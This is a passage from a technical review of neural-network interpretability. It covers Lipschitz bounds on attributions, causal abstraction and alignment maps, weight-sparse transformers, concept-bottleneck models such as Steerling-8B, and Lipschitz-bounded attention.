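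The bound is more useful when almost all of the baseline is close to the input. Suppose 999 of 1,000 baseline examples lie 0.5 below $x$, and $f$ rises with slope 1 from there to $f(x)=0$. The output for those examples is −0.5, so the last one would need an output of 499.5 to bring the score to 0. If $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, that example must be at least 499.5 away from $x$. But when the baseline is a whole dataset, much of it usually lies far from any one input.

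### Testing the network directly

The Lipschitz constant helps more if the user ignores attributions, changes the feature and runs the network again. Suppose the output is either 0 throughout a range of length $\delta$ or reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in it. An $L$-Lipschitz function that reaches $\varepsilon$ stays above 0 for a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on each side. A random query therefore detects it with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, or half that if the peak is at the end of the range. Bilodeau and colleagues give the sensitivity after $n$ queries as

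$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n,$$

with no false alarms. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=1$, a sensitivity of 90% takes 11 queries if $L=1$, 114 if $L=10$ and about 11,500 if $L=1{,}000$. Without any bound on $L$, no number of queries is enough, because the output could spike between them.

The number of queries also grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for ten pixels and a 1-Lipschitz network, about 20,000 queries would have a more than 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output caused by a 5% change in the pixels.

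They argue that the gradient is enough for very small changes. They claim that for some radius $\delta$, the gradient at $x$ always distinguishes a feature that can move the output by more than $\varepsilon\delta$ from one that can move it by at most half as much. But their proof chooses $\delta$ separately for each function, so it doesn't give one radius for a whole class. The functions 0 and $Cx^2$ have the same gradient at 0, but for any radius $\delta$, a large enough $C$ makes the second change by more than $\varepsilon\delta$ within that radius. The claim is correct if the gradient has a known Lipschitz constant $\beta$, since any radius up to $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$ then works.

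### Results on trained networks

Networks that come from ordinary training might be easier to explain than the ones in a proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They took 20 examples from each dataset, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether attributions could predict if raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

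SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On some of the tabular datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence because each feature was a single pixel and the SHAP software estimated scores by hiding groups of pixels. They are of little use for judging whether a heat map picks out the right region.

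Integrated gradients did much better in Caicedo and colleagues' tests, but those tests concerned the effect of setting a feature to its baseline value. Bilodeau and colleagues asked about the effect of small changes around the input, and a user who wants to know that needs a different method.

### Algorithms and interventions

Researchers who study a network's internal activations often want to explain more than single outputs. They want to know which algorithm the network carries out. In this field, an algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. Take the task of deciding whether two pairs of inputs agree, in the sense that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. One algorithm for it is

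$$B_1=[x_1=x_2],\qquad B_2=[x_3=x_4],\qquad C=[B_1=B_2],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything that depends on it. In an interchange intervention, the value comes from running the algorithm on another input. Researchers do the same to the network by copying the activations that they think represent $B_1$ from one run into another. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of these exchanges after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. If the two always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

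Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, construct a network for this task with inputs of 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

The first two units are both 0 when $x_1=x_2$, and otherwise one of them is 1, so this pair represents $B_1$. On the input $(1,0,1,0)$ both equalities are false, and the answer is 1. Copying the first two units from a run on $(1,1,0,0)$ makes $B_1$ true, and the answer should change to 0.

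Trained networks rarely give each variable its own units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function $\varphi$ that turns a layer's activations $h$ into a new list $z=\varphi(h)$, in which each variable has its own entries. They exchange those entries and apply $\varphi^{-1}$ to convert the result back to activations. They usually train $\varphi$ to maximize interchange accuracy.

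Most causal abstraction methods allow only rotations and reflections, which are linear maps. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores each piece of information in a linear subspace of its activations, such as a line or a plane. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map.

### How the map can do the computation

Another example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much an alignment map can change. Imagine a model that stores two bits, $d_1=B_1$ and $d_2=C$. It has already worked out the answer and only has to copy $d_2$ to the output. Now apply the map

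$$(d_1,d_2)\mapsto(d_1,\,[d_1=d_2]).$$

The map is invertible, and its second entry is $B_2$, because $C$ is 1 exactly when $B_1$ and $B_2$ match. Under this map, the model passes every interchange test for the algorithm that stores $B_1$ and $B_2$ and then compares them.

Suppose the model stores $(1,0)$, so that $B_1=1$ and $B_2=0$, and a researcher replaces $B_2$ with the value 1 from another run. The inverse map turns the new pair $(1,1)$ into the stored bits $(1,1)$, and the model outputs 1, as the algorithm requires. But after the replacement, the inverse map made the comparison and supplied the result to the model, which didn't compare anything itself.

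Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen in almost any network. If there is no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that satisfies five conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
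3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each variable its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition can fail in a ReLU network because the network may map different inputs to the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy this condition with probability 1 if their numbers have unlimited precision.

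The proof constructs the map in two steps. The first gives every activation vector its own number in each entry of $z$, which is possible because there are only countably many vectors but uncountably many real numbers. Any single entry then identifies the whole vector, and hence the values of all the algorithm's variables. After an exchange, the entries of $z$ come from different inputs and usually form a combination that no ordinary run produces. The inverse map can send such a combination anywhere, so the second step sends it to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

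Sutter and colleagues call this construction an extreme form of overfitting. A computer also cannot exactly implement a map that stores a whole activation vector in one number. The theorem therefore leaves open whether training would find a misleading map.

### Perfect scores on random networks

Sutter and colleagues tested this by training alignment maps of increasing power. The non-linear maps were reversible residual networks, which are invertible by design. For the equality task, they used a small feedforward network and replaced each input with a list of four numbers. With linear maps, accuracy for the variables $B_1$ and $B_2$ fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network represents them earlier. With a ten-layer non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were represented. The most powerful map reached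 over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

No map worked well for another algorithm, which copies the first input into a variable and computes the answer from there. Accuracy stayed near 50%. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists for this algorithm too. Further tests suggest that the trained map was too small to represent it, so in practice even a fairly powerful map can't fit every algorithm.

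The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to". The algorithm has one inner variable that records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Only the two largest models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet with an eight-layer map, interchange accuracy was 100% for models of every size with random weights.

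The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they don't solve the task, but its proof suggests how they could score so well. On an ordinary run, the map and its inverse cancel out, so the model gives its own answer, right or wrong. After an exchange, the inverse map can set the activations, so the model only needs to have some activations that make it output the right name.

Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Maps with one or two layers eventually reached perfect accuracy, and linear maps came close to it only at the end of training, roughly in step with the model's performance. This suggests that training put the variable into a simpler form. An eight-layer map couldn't have revealed this, since its accuracy was nearly perfect from the start.

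### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to keep the map linear, which does exclude the misleading map in the two-bit example. In one exchange, the current run stores $(1,0)$ and takes $B_2$ from a run that stores $(0,0)$, and the algorithm requires $d_2$ to go from 0 to 1. In another, the current run stores $(1,1)$ and takes $B_2$ from a run that stores $(0,1)$, and the algorithm requires $d_2$ to go from 1 to 0. With a rotation, the change in $d_2$ depends only on the difference between the two runs, which is $(-1,0)$ in both exchanges. The rotation therefore changes $d_2$ by the same amount both times and must fail at least once.

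However, linearity is an assumption about the network that may be wrong. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle, numbers along a helix, and sequences that recurrent networks store non-linearly. A linear method can still handle a circle, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains it, and both coordinates can then be exchanged together. But if no subspace separates a variable from the rest, a linear search will miss it. Linear maps can also be too powerful. Their interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task.

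A second reply is that a genuine alignment should generalise. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on new sentences, so the perfect scores on random models weren't simple memorisation, but those sentences reused the same names. When the researchers trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also think generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach these questions. Such a test is useful only if correct maps pass it, and researchers can check that only on networks whose algorithm they already know.

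Others would limit the alignment map's complexity. A strict limit can hide information that the network uses, but a loose one lets almost any algorithm fit. The same debate arose earlier over probes, small models that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable instead of reading it. Some researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, others plotted its accuracy against its complexity, and others preferred the probe with the shortest description. According to Sutter and colleagues, nobody settled the debate over probes, and they know of no principled way to choose the limit for alignment maps either, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

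### A Lipschitz bound on the map

Sutter and colleagues vary the depth and width of the map, not its Lipschitz constant, but we can work out from their definitions what bounding that constant would do. Let $M$ be the Lipschitz constant of $\varphi$ and $M'$ that of $\varphi^{-1}$. Limiting $M$ alone achieves nothing, because dividing $\varphi$ by a large enough number makes $M$ as small as we like and increases $M'$ by the same factor. Rescaling doesn't change the product $K=MM'$, which is always at least 1.

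If $K=1$, the map preserves all distances up to a common scale, so it can only be made up of rotations, reflections, shifts and rescalings. The strictest possible Lipschitz bound is therefore almost the same as the usual linear restriction.

A looser bound doesn't exclude the misleading map in the two-bit example. Suppose the four stored states are the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The map has to swap the two corners with $d_1=0$ and leave the other two in place. It can do this by rotating a disc around the midpoint of the left side by half a turn, with the rotation fading to zero by the time it reaches the right corners. This map is continuous and passes every interchange test. With a suitable fade, it stretches or shrinks no distance by more than a factor of 4.15, so $K$ is only about 17.

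The bound is more useful if the later layers of the network also have a known Lipschitz constant $L$. Suppose the activations in two runs are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart. Exchanging entries changes $z$ by at most $M\varepsilon$, which changes the activations by at most $K\varepsilon$ and the output by at most $LK\varepsilon$. If the algorithm requires a different answer, and the output has to move by at least $m$ to give it, then

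$$K\ge\frac{m}{L\varepsilon}.$$

With $L=1$, $m=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, any map that passes the test has $K\ge100$, so a limit of 20 on $K$ would rule it out. With $L=10{,}000$, the inequality only requires $K\ge0.01$, which is compatible with that limit. Limiting both $K$ and $L$ would prevent a map from turning tiny differences between activations into different answers. This would be difficult for language models because of their attention layers. It's also unclear whether the random Pythia models needed maps with a large $K$, but an experiment could measure this.

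### Where the assumption goes

If designers drop an assumption from a network, whoever explains the network has to build one into the explanation method. Philosophers met this problem before deep learning, when they asked what it takes for a physical system such as a brain to carry out a computation. Geiger and colleagues recount that early answers required only some mapping from physical states to the states of a program. Critics argued that such mappings are too easy to find, which convinced many philosophers that the mapping must meet stricter conditions.

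Moving the assumption into the method means that it may be false of the network being studied. An additive network is additive by design, but a linear alignment map assumes that the network stores variables linearly. If the network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear search can give the same low accuracy as it would if the variable were absent.

Even with a restricted method, more than one explanation can fit. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Méloux and others found that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Circuits, the subsets of units that carry out a behaviour, are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose two units each compute $x$, which is never negative, and the output is the larger of the two. Either unit alone reproduces the output when the other is set to 0, so there are two equally small circuits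 with no units in common. Removing one unit at a time suggests that neither matters, because the other still supplies $x$. Before calling either unit the cause of the output, a researcher has to decide whether a cause must be necessary, sufficient or merely active at the time.

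## What restrictions cost in language models

Explanations of unrestricted networks can be ambiguous, so some researchers have gone back to restricting the network, this time in language models. They have set most weights to zero, passed predictions through named concepts, or bounded the Lipschitz constant.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, and engineers call the vector's entries channels. Two kinds of layer update these vectors. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small feedforward network that processes each position in the text separately. An attention layer moves information between positions. At every position $i$ it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and its output is a weighted average of the values up to that point:

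$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}P_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_l}}.$$

Positions whose keys match the query get most of the attention weight. A layer usually contains many attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron connects to every channel. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2025) describes models in which each neuron connects to only a few channels. Such a model can't easily spread one concept over many channels, so its parts should be easier to name.

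After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, and sets the others to zero. It still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if an update makes it large enough. The share of nonzero weights falls gradually during the first half of training, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The models also keep only the largest quarter of their activations at most points in the network. A table of which token tends to follow which stays dense, because its meaning is obvious and it means common pairs don't have to be stored in the sparse weights.

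The models learned to predict Python code that other OpenAI models had written. To study how the models predict code, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still did the job. They gave every neuron and channel an on–off switch and trained the switches to minimise

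$$\text{task loss}+c\times\text{number of parts switched on}.$$

When a part is off, its activation is fixed at its average over the training data rather than at zero. An on–off switch has no useful gradient, so training used the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

One study compared a sparse model and a dense model that predicted code equally well. At any given level of task performance, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. The circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the task, since freezing everything else left performance intact, while removing only the circuit severely damaged it.

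The comparison counts individual neurons, channels and weights, which favours a model trained to align its concepts with them. A dense model might have an equally simple circuit along other directions in its activations, but a researcher would need an alignment map to find it, and such maps introduce ambiguity.

### Two circuits

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a neuron or channel and an edge is a nonzero weight. It works as follows:

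1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant. Most of the attention weight therefore goes to the opening mark, and the head copies its type.
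4. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one.

A person can check every step by reading nine numbers. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model. This circuit uses 9 of them, so the components also contribute to other behaviour. Only some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data.

The bracket-counting task requires the model to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head with nearly uniform weights averages that channel's values over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold.

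An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. If a list has two opening brackets among 10 tokens, the detector's average is 0.2, so the model correctly classifies the list as nested. With the same two brackets among 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should misclassify the list as flat.

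Gao and colleagues found that the complete, unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. They could also make the unpruned model close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. These results are unusually good evidence for an explanation, because the circuit predicted an error that nobody had been looking for, and the prediction held outside the sparse model.

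These were among the easiest cases. The team chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. In the bracket circuit, the next attention layer nearly repeated the averaging, so they removed the duplicate by hand and scaled up the original to compensate. The six channels in the resulting circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the components left out of the description have another 1,217. The team acknowledge that tracing such a circuit without first choosing a task would probably be difficult.

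### The cost of sparse weights

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights break up. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for its other circuits. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not make them as efficient as dense ones, because it would need extra space for wiring.

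Making a model of fixed size sparser produces simpler circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. The team has not yet managed to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the abilities of the best dense ones, and they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

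Small circuits for chosen tasks also don't show how much of a sparse model people can understand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) tested single weights instead. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model describe those places as a short computer program. They then checked the description by restoring the weight only at the places the program identified.

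Suppose removing a weight raises the average loss by 0.010. If restoring the weight only at the places in the text that match its description reduces this increase to 0.002, those places account for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else instead reduces the increase only to 0.009, the other places account for 10%. A description passes if the first figure is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the description covers no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes descriptions that are true almost everywhere.

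The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. Drori's two models have the same architecture and were trained on the same simple stories, which makes them the fairest comparison.

| Model | On the text used to write the description | On new text | Reliably, across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
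| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

On the original text, Drori's sparse model has 1.6 times as many interpretable weights as the dense one. Under the strictest test it has more than six times as many, so most of the dense model's apparent successes were descriptions that didn't hold up. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. (The abstract puts the overall share at 12 to 31%, which doesn't match any of these columns.)

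Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model failed the strictest test. Even a description that passes specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Sparsity has let researchers understand some small behaviours from beginning to end, but most of the model remains unexplained.

### Bridges to dense models

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps them back.

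Training requires each side of a bridge to predict the other. It also runs hybrids, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalises them if their predictions differ from the dense model's. Two four-layer models have eight points where a run could cross, so it could switch between them in $2^8=256$ ways. Training used only hybrids that cross once.

They tested the result by changing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense one. When they changed the channel that represents the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In another task, changing a channel that marks lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

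A bridge is a kind of alignment map and raises some of the same doubts. The decoder is linear, which limits how much of the task it can do by itself. But the team chose both channels by hand, and a successful change shows only that the dense model responds to a direction, not that it uses the sparse model's circuit. They call the results preliminary. To use less compute, they suggest training a bridged model only on text involving one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

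### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A sparse model's parts have no names until somebody studies them. A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and others introduced in 2020, has the names from the start. It first predicts a list of human-chosen concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

$$x\;\to\;c\;\to\;y.$$

A bird classifier might first predict concepts such as beak shape and wing colour, then use them to predict the species. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as the answers, but a user can correct a concept and see how the answer changes. The second step is usually linear with fixed coefficients, whereas a self-explaining network's coefficients can vary with the input.

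When a model must answer from a set of concepts, those concepts may omit something the answer depends on. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, an April 2026 survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues, uses the term "alignment tax" for the general problem that making a representation match human concepts can limit what it expresses or require extra labels.

A less obvious problem is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond what its name describes. Suppose a model gives the concept "sports" a score of 0.90 for articles about men and 0.95 for articles about women. If the next step multiplies the score by 100, the difference becomes 5, which is enough to change the answer. The explanation would show the correct size of the concept's influence, but a reader would attribute the change to sports when it came from gender. A bound of $L$ on the next step's Lipschitz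 constant would limit the effect of this difference to $0.05L$, though many small leaks could still add up.

Designers can reduce leakage by training the second step on the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores. This lowers accuracy, so they often add a side channel for information the concepts miss. The user then has to work out how much of the answer depends on the side channel.

### Steerling-8B

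Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, is the largest model built around named concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), its developers Madsen, Ismail and colleagues reject the idea that interpretability has to weaken a model. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

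Guide Labs needed far more labels than people could write, so it built a system that extracted about 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. The concepts range from broad subjects to tone, and each label applies to a passage rather than a single word.

Just before the output, a concept module splits the transformer's final vector $h$ into three parts:

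$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u.$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of directions for about 101,000 concepts that the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Each token's score is a linear function of $\bar h$, so it splits exactly into one contribution per concept plus one from the remainder.

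The exactness guarantees less than it seems to. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $\bar h=h$. Once training is over, the module passes on the same vector that it received, and the contributions would add up just as exactly if the concepts were meaningless. The form by itself excludes no function, as with FLAN and self-explaining networks. Whatever restriction there is comes from training, which uses several devices:

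- It randomly drops parts of $\varepsilon$, so that the model can't rely on the remainder.
- It penalises the model if the named concepts it detects in a passage differ from the labels.
- It trains $\hat u$ to reproduce whatever the correct named concepts leave out of $h$.
- It penalises correlation between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, to keep the discovered concepts from duplicating the named ones.
- It sometimes replaces the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones. This happens every time at first and less often later.

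The last device guards against leakage but can't remove it completely, because training can still push extra information into the model's predictions whenever the model uses them.

When a label covers a whole passage, training combines the model's predictions at the masked tokens into one probability that the concept occurs at least once. If the model gives a concept the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three masked tokens, the combined probability is $1-0.9\times0.8\times0.5=0.64$, which training compares with the label. The model has to learn which words express the concept, because the label doesn't identify them.

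Steerling's training also helps with the choice of baseline for integrated gradients. The model trained on masked tokens throughout, so a mask is a natural stand-in for missing information. However, it trained only on the two ends of the path from the mask to the real token, not on the vectors between them as Madsen and colleagues say.

### The developer's evidence

To measure how much the concept module reduces performance, Guide Labs trained four families of smaller models: next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. Training computation varied about a thousandfold within each family. Madsen and colleagues report that the module caused only a small, fixed shift in the scaling exponents, which describe how performance changes with computation. They conclude that the performance lost to interpretability doesn't grow with scale.

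That conclusion depends on which exponent shifts. If loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.050}$ in one family and $C^{-0.048}$ in the other, where $C$ is computation, then the gap between them is small but not constant. The ratio of the losses grows by 1.4% with a thousandfold increase in $C$ and by 2.8% with a millionfold increase.

The curves predicted Steerling's loss to within 0.11 nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. An error of 0.11 nats changes perplexity by about 12%, which could hide a modest drop in performance caused by the restrictions.

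Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its benchmark scores are on average within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is a respectable result, but those models also differ from Steerling in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate how much the concept module lowered its scores. The four families provide a better-controlled comparison.

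The claim that interpretability improves with scale is based on four measures. Larger models predicted the concept labels better, kept named and discovered concepts more separate, relied less on the remainder, and learned concept directions that pointed to words another language model judged more fitting.

Some of this improvement is ordinary capability. A larger model is better at predicting most things, including the labels that an automatic system has attached to a text. The measure of reliance on the remainder has a different weakness, because it counts named and discovered concepts together:

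$$\frac{|\text{named}|+|\text{discovered}|}{|\text{named}|+|\text{discovered}|+|\text{remainder}|}.$$

If a token's score consists of 1 from named concepts, 8.5 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the remainder, the measure is 95%, although only 10% of the score comes from concepts with names users can read. None of the four measures tests whether people can predict what a larger model will do.

### Tests by other researchers

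All of these results come from the company that built the model. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) ran an outside test in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, which presents a theory of interpretable design and proposes a rival to Steerling. They measured how many of the 33,000 named concepts Steerling's final vector depends on. The 500 or so most active concepts, about 1.5% of the total, accounted for nearly all of the vector's sensitivity to changes.

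However, they had first removed the discovered concepts from the calculation. The remainder is a function of the named concepts almost by definition, so the test can't show how much of Steerling's normal output passes through them. It does show that the named part alone is hard to read, since few people could keep track of 500 concepts for a single word. When Barbiero and colleagues kept only the 16 most active concepts, the model's predictions got worse.

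They also tested whether automatic labels can be trusted, though with images rather than Steerling's own labelling system. They showed two vision-language models pairs of pictures and asked which was redder. The answers were often wrong, and sometimes changed when the pictures were swapped.

Their most informative experiment compared small models trained from scratch on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. A pure concept bottleneck, which has no side channel, had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. A bottleneck with an unrestricted side channel and a small imitation of Steerling each closed most of the gap. Their own design did best of the interpretable models.

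That design trains a concept part and a side channel at the same time. The concept part learns only from its own errors, and the side channel learns to supply what the concepts miss. A user can switch off the side channel to recover the concept model. The design also encourages the side channel's output to stay the same when concepts change, so that if switching off "round" lowers a score by 0.5 in the concept model, it also lowers the score by 0.5 in the full model.

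They then changed the concepts directly. With an unrestricted side channel, these changes had about a third of the effect they had in the pure bottleneck. Their own design kept about twice as much of the effect as the unrestricted channel did. The imitation of Steerling showed the weakest average effect, but when they suppressed a whole group of related concepts, the probability of the corresponding words fell almost to zero. These two results are hard to compare with the others because Steerling's method adds a concept's direction to earlier layers instead of changing its score in the concept module.

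### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz condition ensures that small changes inside a model can't have large effects, though it doesn't label any of the model's parts. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that ordinary attention doesn't satisfy even the weakest form of the condition.

An example with three tokens shows why. Let each token be a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, let every token attend to all three, and let the tokens be 0, $t$ and $-t$. The query at the first token is 0, so all three tokens get a weight of $\tfrac13$ and the output there is 0. If the first token changes to a small number $s$, the scores of the other two become $st$ and $-st$, and the weights shift towards $t$. At $s=0$ the output changes at the rate

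$$\frac{2t^2+1}{3}.$$

Dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that covers all inputs. For example, take one attention head with all weights set to 1 and three scalar tokens, $0$, $t$ and $-t$. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is $(2t^2+1)/3$, which is 67 for $t=10$ and 6,667 for $t=100$. With $t=100$, changing the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to about 57.5. The input appears in both the values and the scores that weight them, so large tokens have a large effect on both.

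The problem disappears if the tokens are bounded. With $t$ no greater than 1, the same rate is at most 1. Most transformers do bound the vectors that enter attention, by dividing each one by its typical size. A common version computes

$$N(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2)+\epsilon}},$$

which limits the length of the result to $\sqrt d$ for a vector with $d$ channels. On vectors of limited length, attention has a finite constant.

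But the division can also be steep near zero, where it multiplies differences by $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, or about 316 for the common choice $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. In a model with 12 layers and two such steps in each, this operation alone would contribute a factor of $316^{24}$, or about $10^{60}$, to the product bound. Normalisation therefore makes the constant finite but does not make it small. The vectors in a trained model are rarely so close to zero, so a local constant would usually be much lower.

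Kim and colleagues instead proposed basing the weights on the distance between tokens rather than their product. In the example, the weights become proportional to $e^{-(x_i-x_j)^2}$. A distant token gets almost no weight, and the rate of change at zero stays below 1.7 however large $t$ is. Their version has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, although the bound on that constant grows with the length of the text.

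### Language models with an enforced bound

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, by Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), is the first serious attempt to train language models under a Lipschitz bound. They limit the norm of every weight matrix throughout training, which also limits the size of the vectors that enter attention, so the models don't need the usual normalisation.

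Newhouse and colleagues trained a language model with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 2 that reached 60% accuracy on text by Shakespeare. On internet text, their model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of the same kind. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$.

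The bound of $10^{264}$ is an upper limit, and the true constant may be far smaller, as it was for the ten-block stack. Accurate language models may therefore not be extremely sensitive, but nobody can yet prove that by limiting each layer separately.

A 10-Lipschitz function may be able to do better than the low accuracy reported at a bound of 10, since scaling down a model's scores lowers its Lipschitz constant without changing its top prediction. As with classifiers, the difficulty comes from combining the bound with a training loss that rewards large differences between scores. Language models also need large differences because users rely on their probabilities as well as their top choice.

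Newhouse and colleagues studied accuracy and stable training, and nobody appears to have tested whether a language model with a small Lipschitz bound is easier to interpret. The guarantees for image explanations carry over poorly to text because a photograph can change by a tiny amount, while replacing one word with another usually changes the input vector by a large amount. If two word vectors are a distance of 1 apart and the bound is 10, swapping the words can change the scores by as much as 10.

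A Lipschitz bound would probably be more useful for studying activations, which vary continuously. It would limit how much an alignment map could rely on tiny differences between activations, and how much a small leak in a concept's score could matter. Researchers could test both effects on a model the size of the one trained on Shakespeare.

### Whether interpretability costs capability

The table compares the restrictions by what they make readable and what they cost:

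| Restriction | What becomes readable | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Most weights set to zero | Small circuits for simple tasks, and roughly a tenth of the nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for equal ability |
| Concepts only | How named concepts produce each prediction | More than ten times the perplexity, in small models |
| Concepts with a side channel | The share of each prediction that passes through named concepts | Benchmark scores within about 10% of models given 2 to 16 times the computation, by the developer's account |
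| Lipschitz bound of 10 | Nothing directly | 21% accuracy instead of 39.4% |

The restriction that reduces performance the least, concepts with a side channel, also rules out the least. Steerling's final vector can take any value that an ordinary transformer's can, so the model unsurprisingly stays competitive. The pure bottleneck does force every prediction through named concepts, and its perplexity rises more than tenfold.

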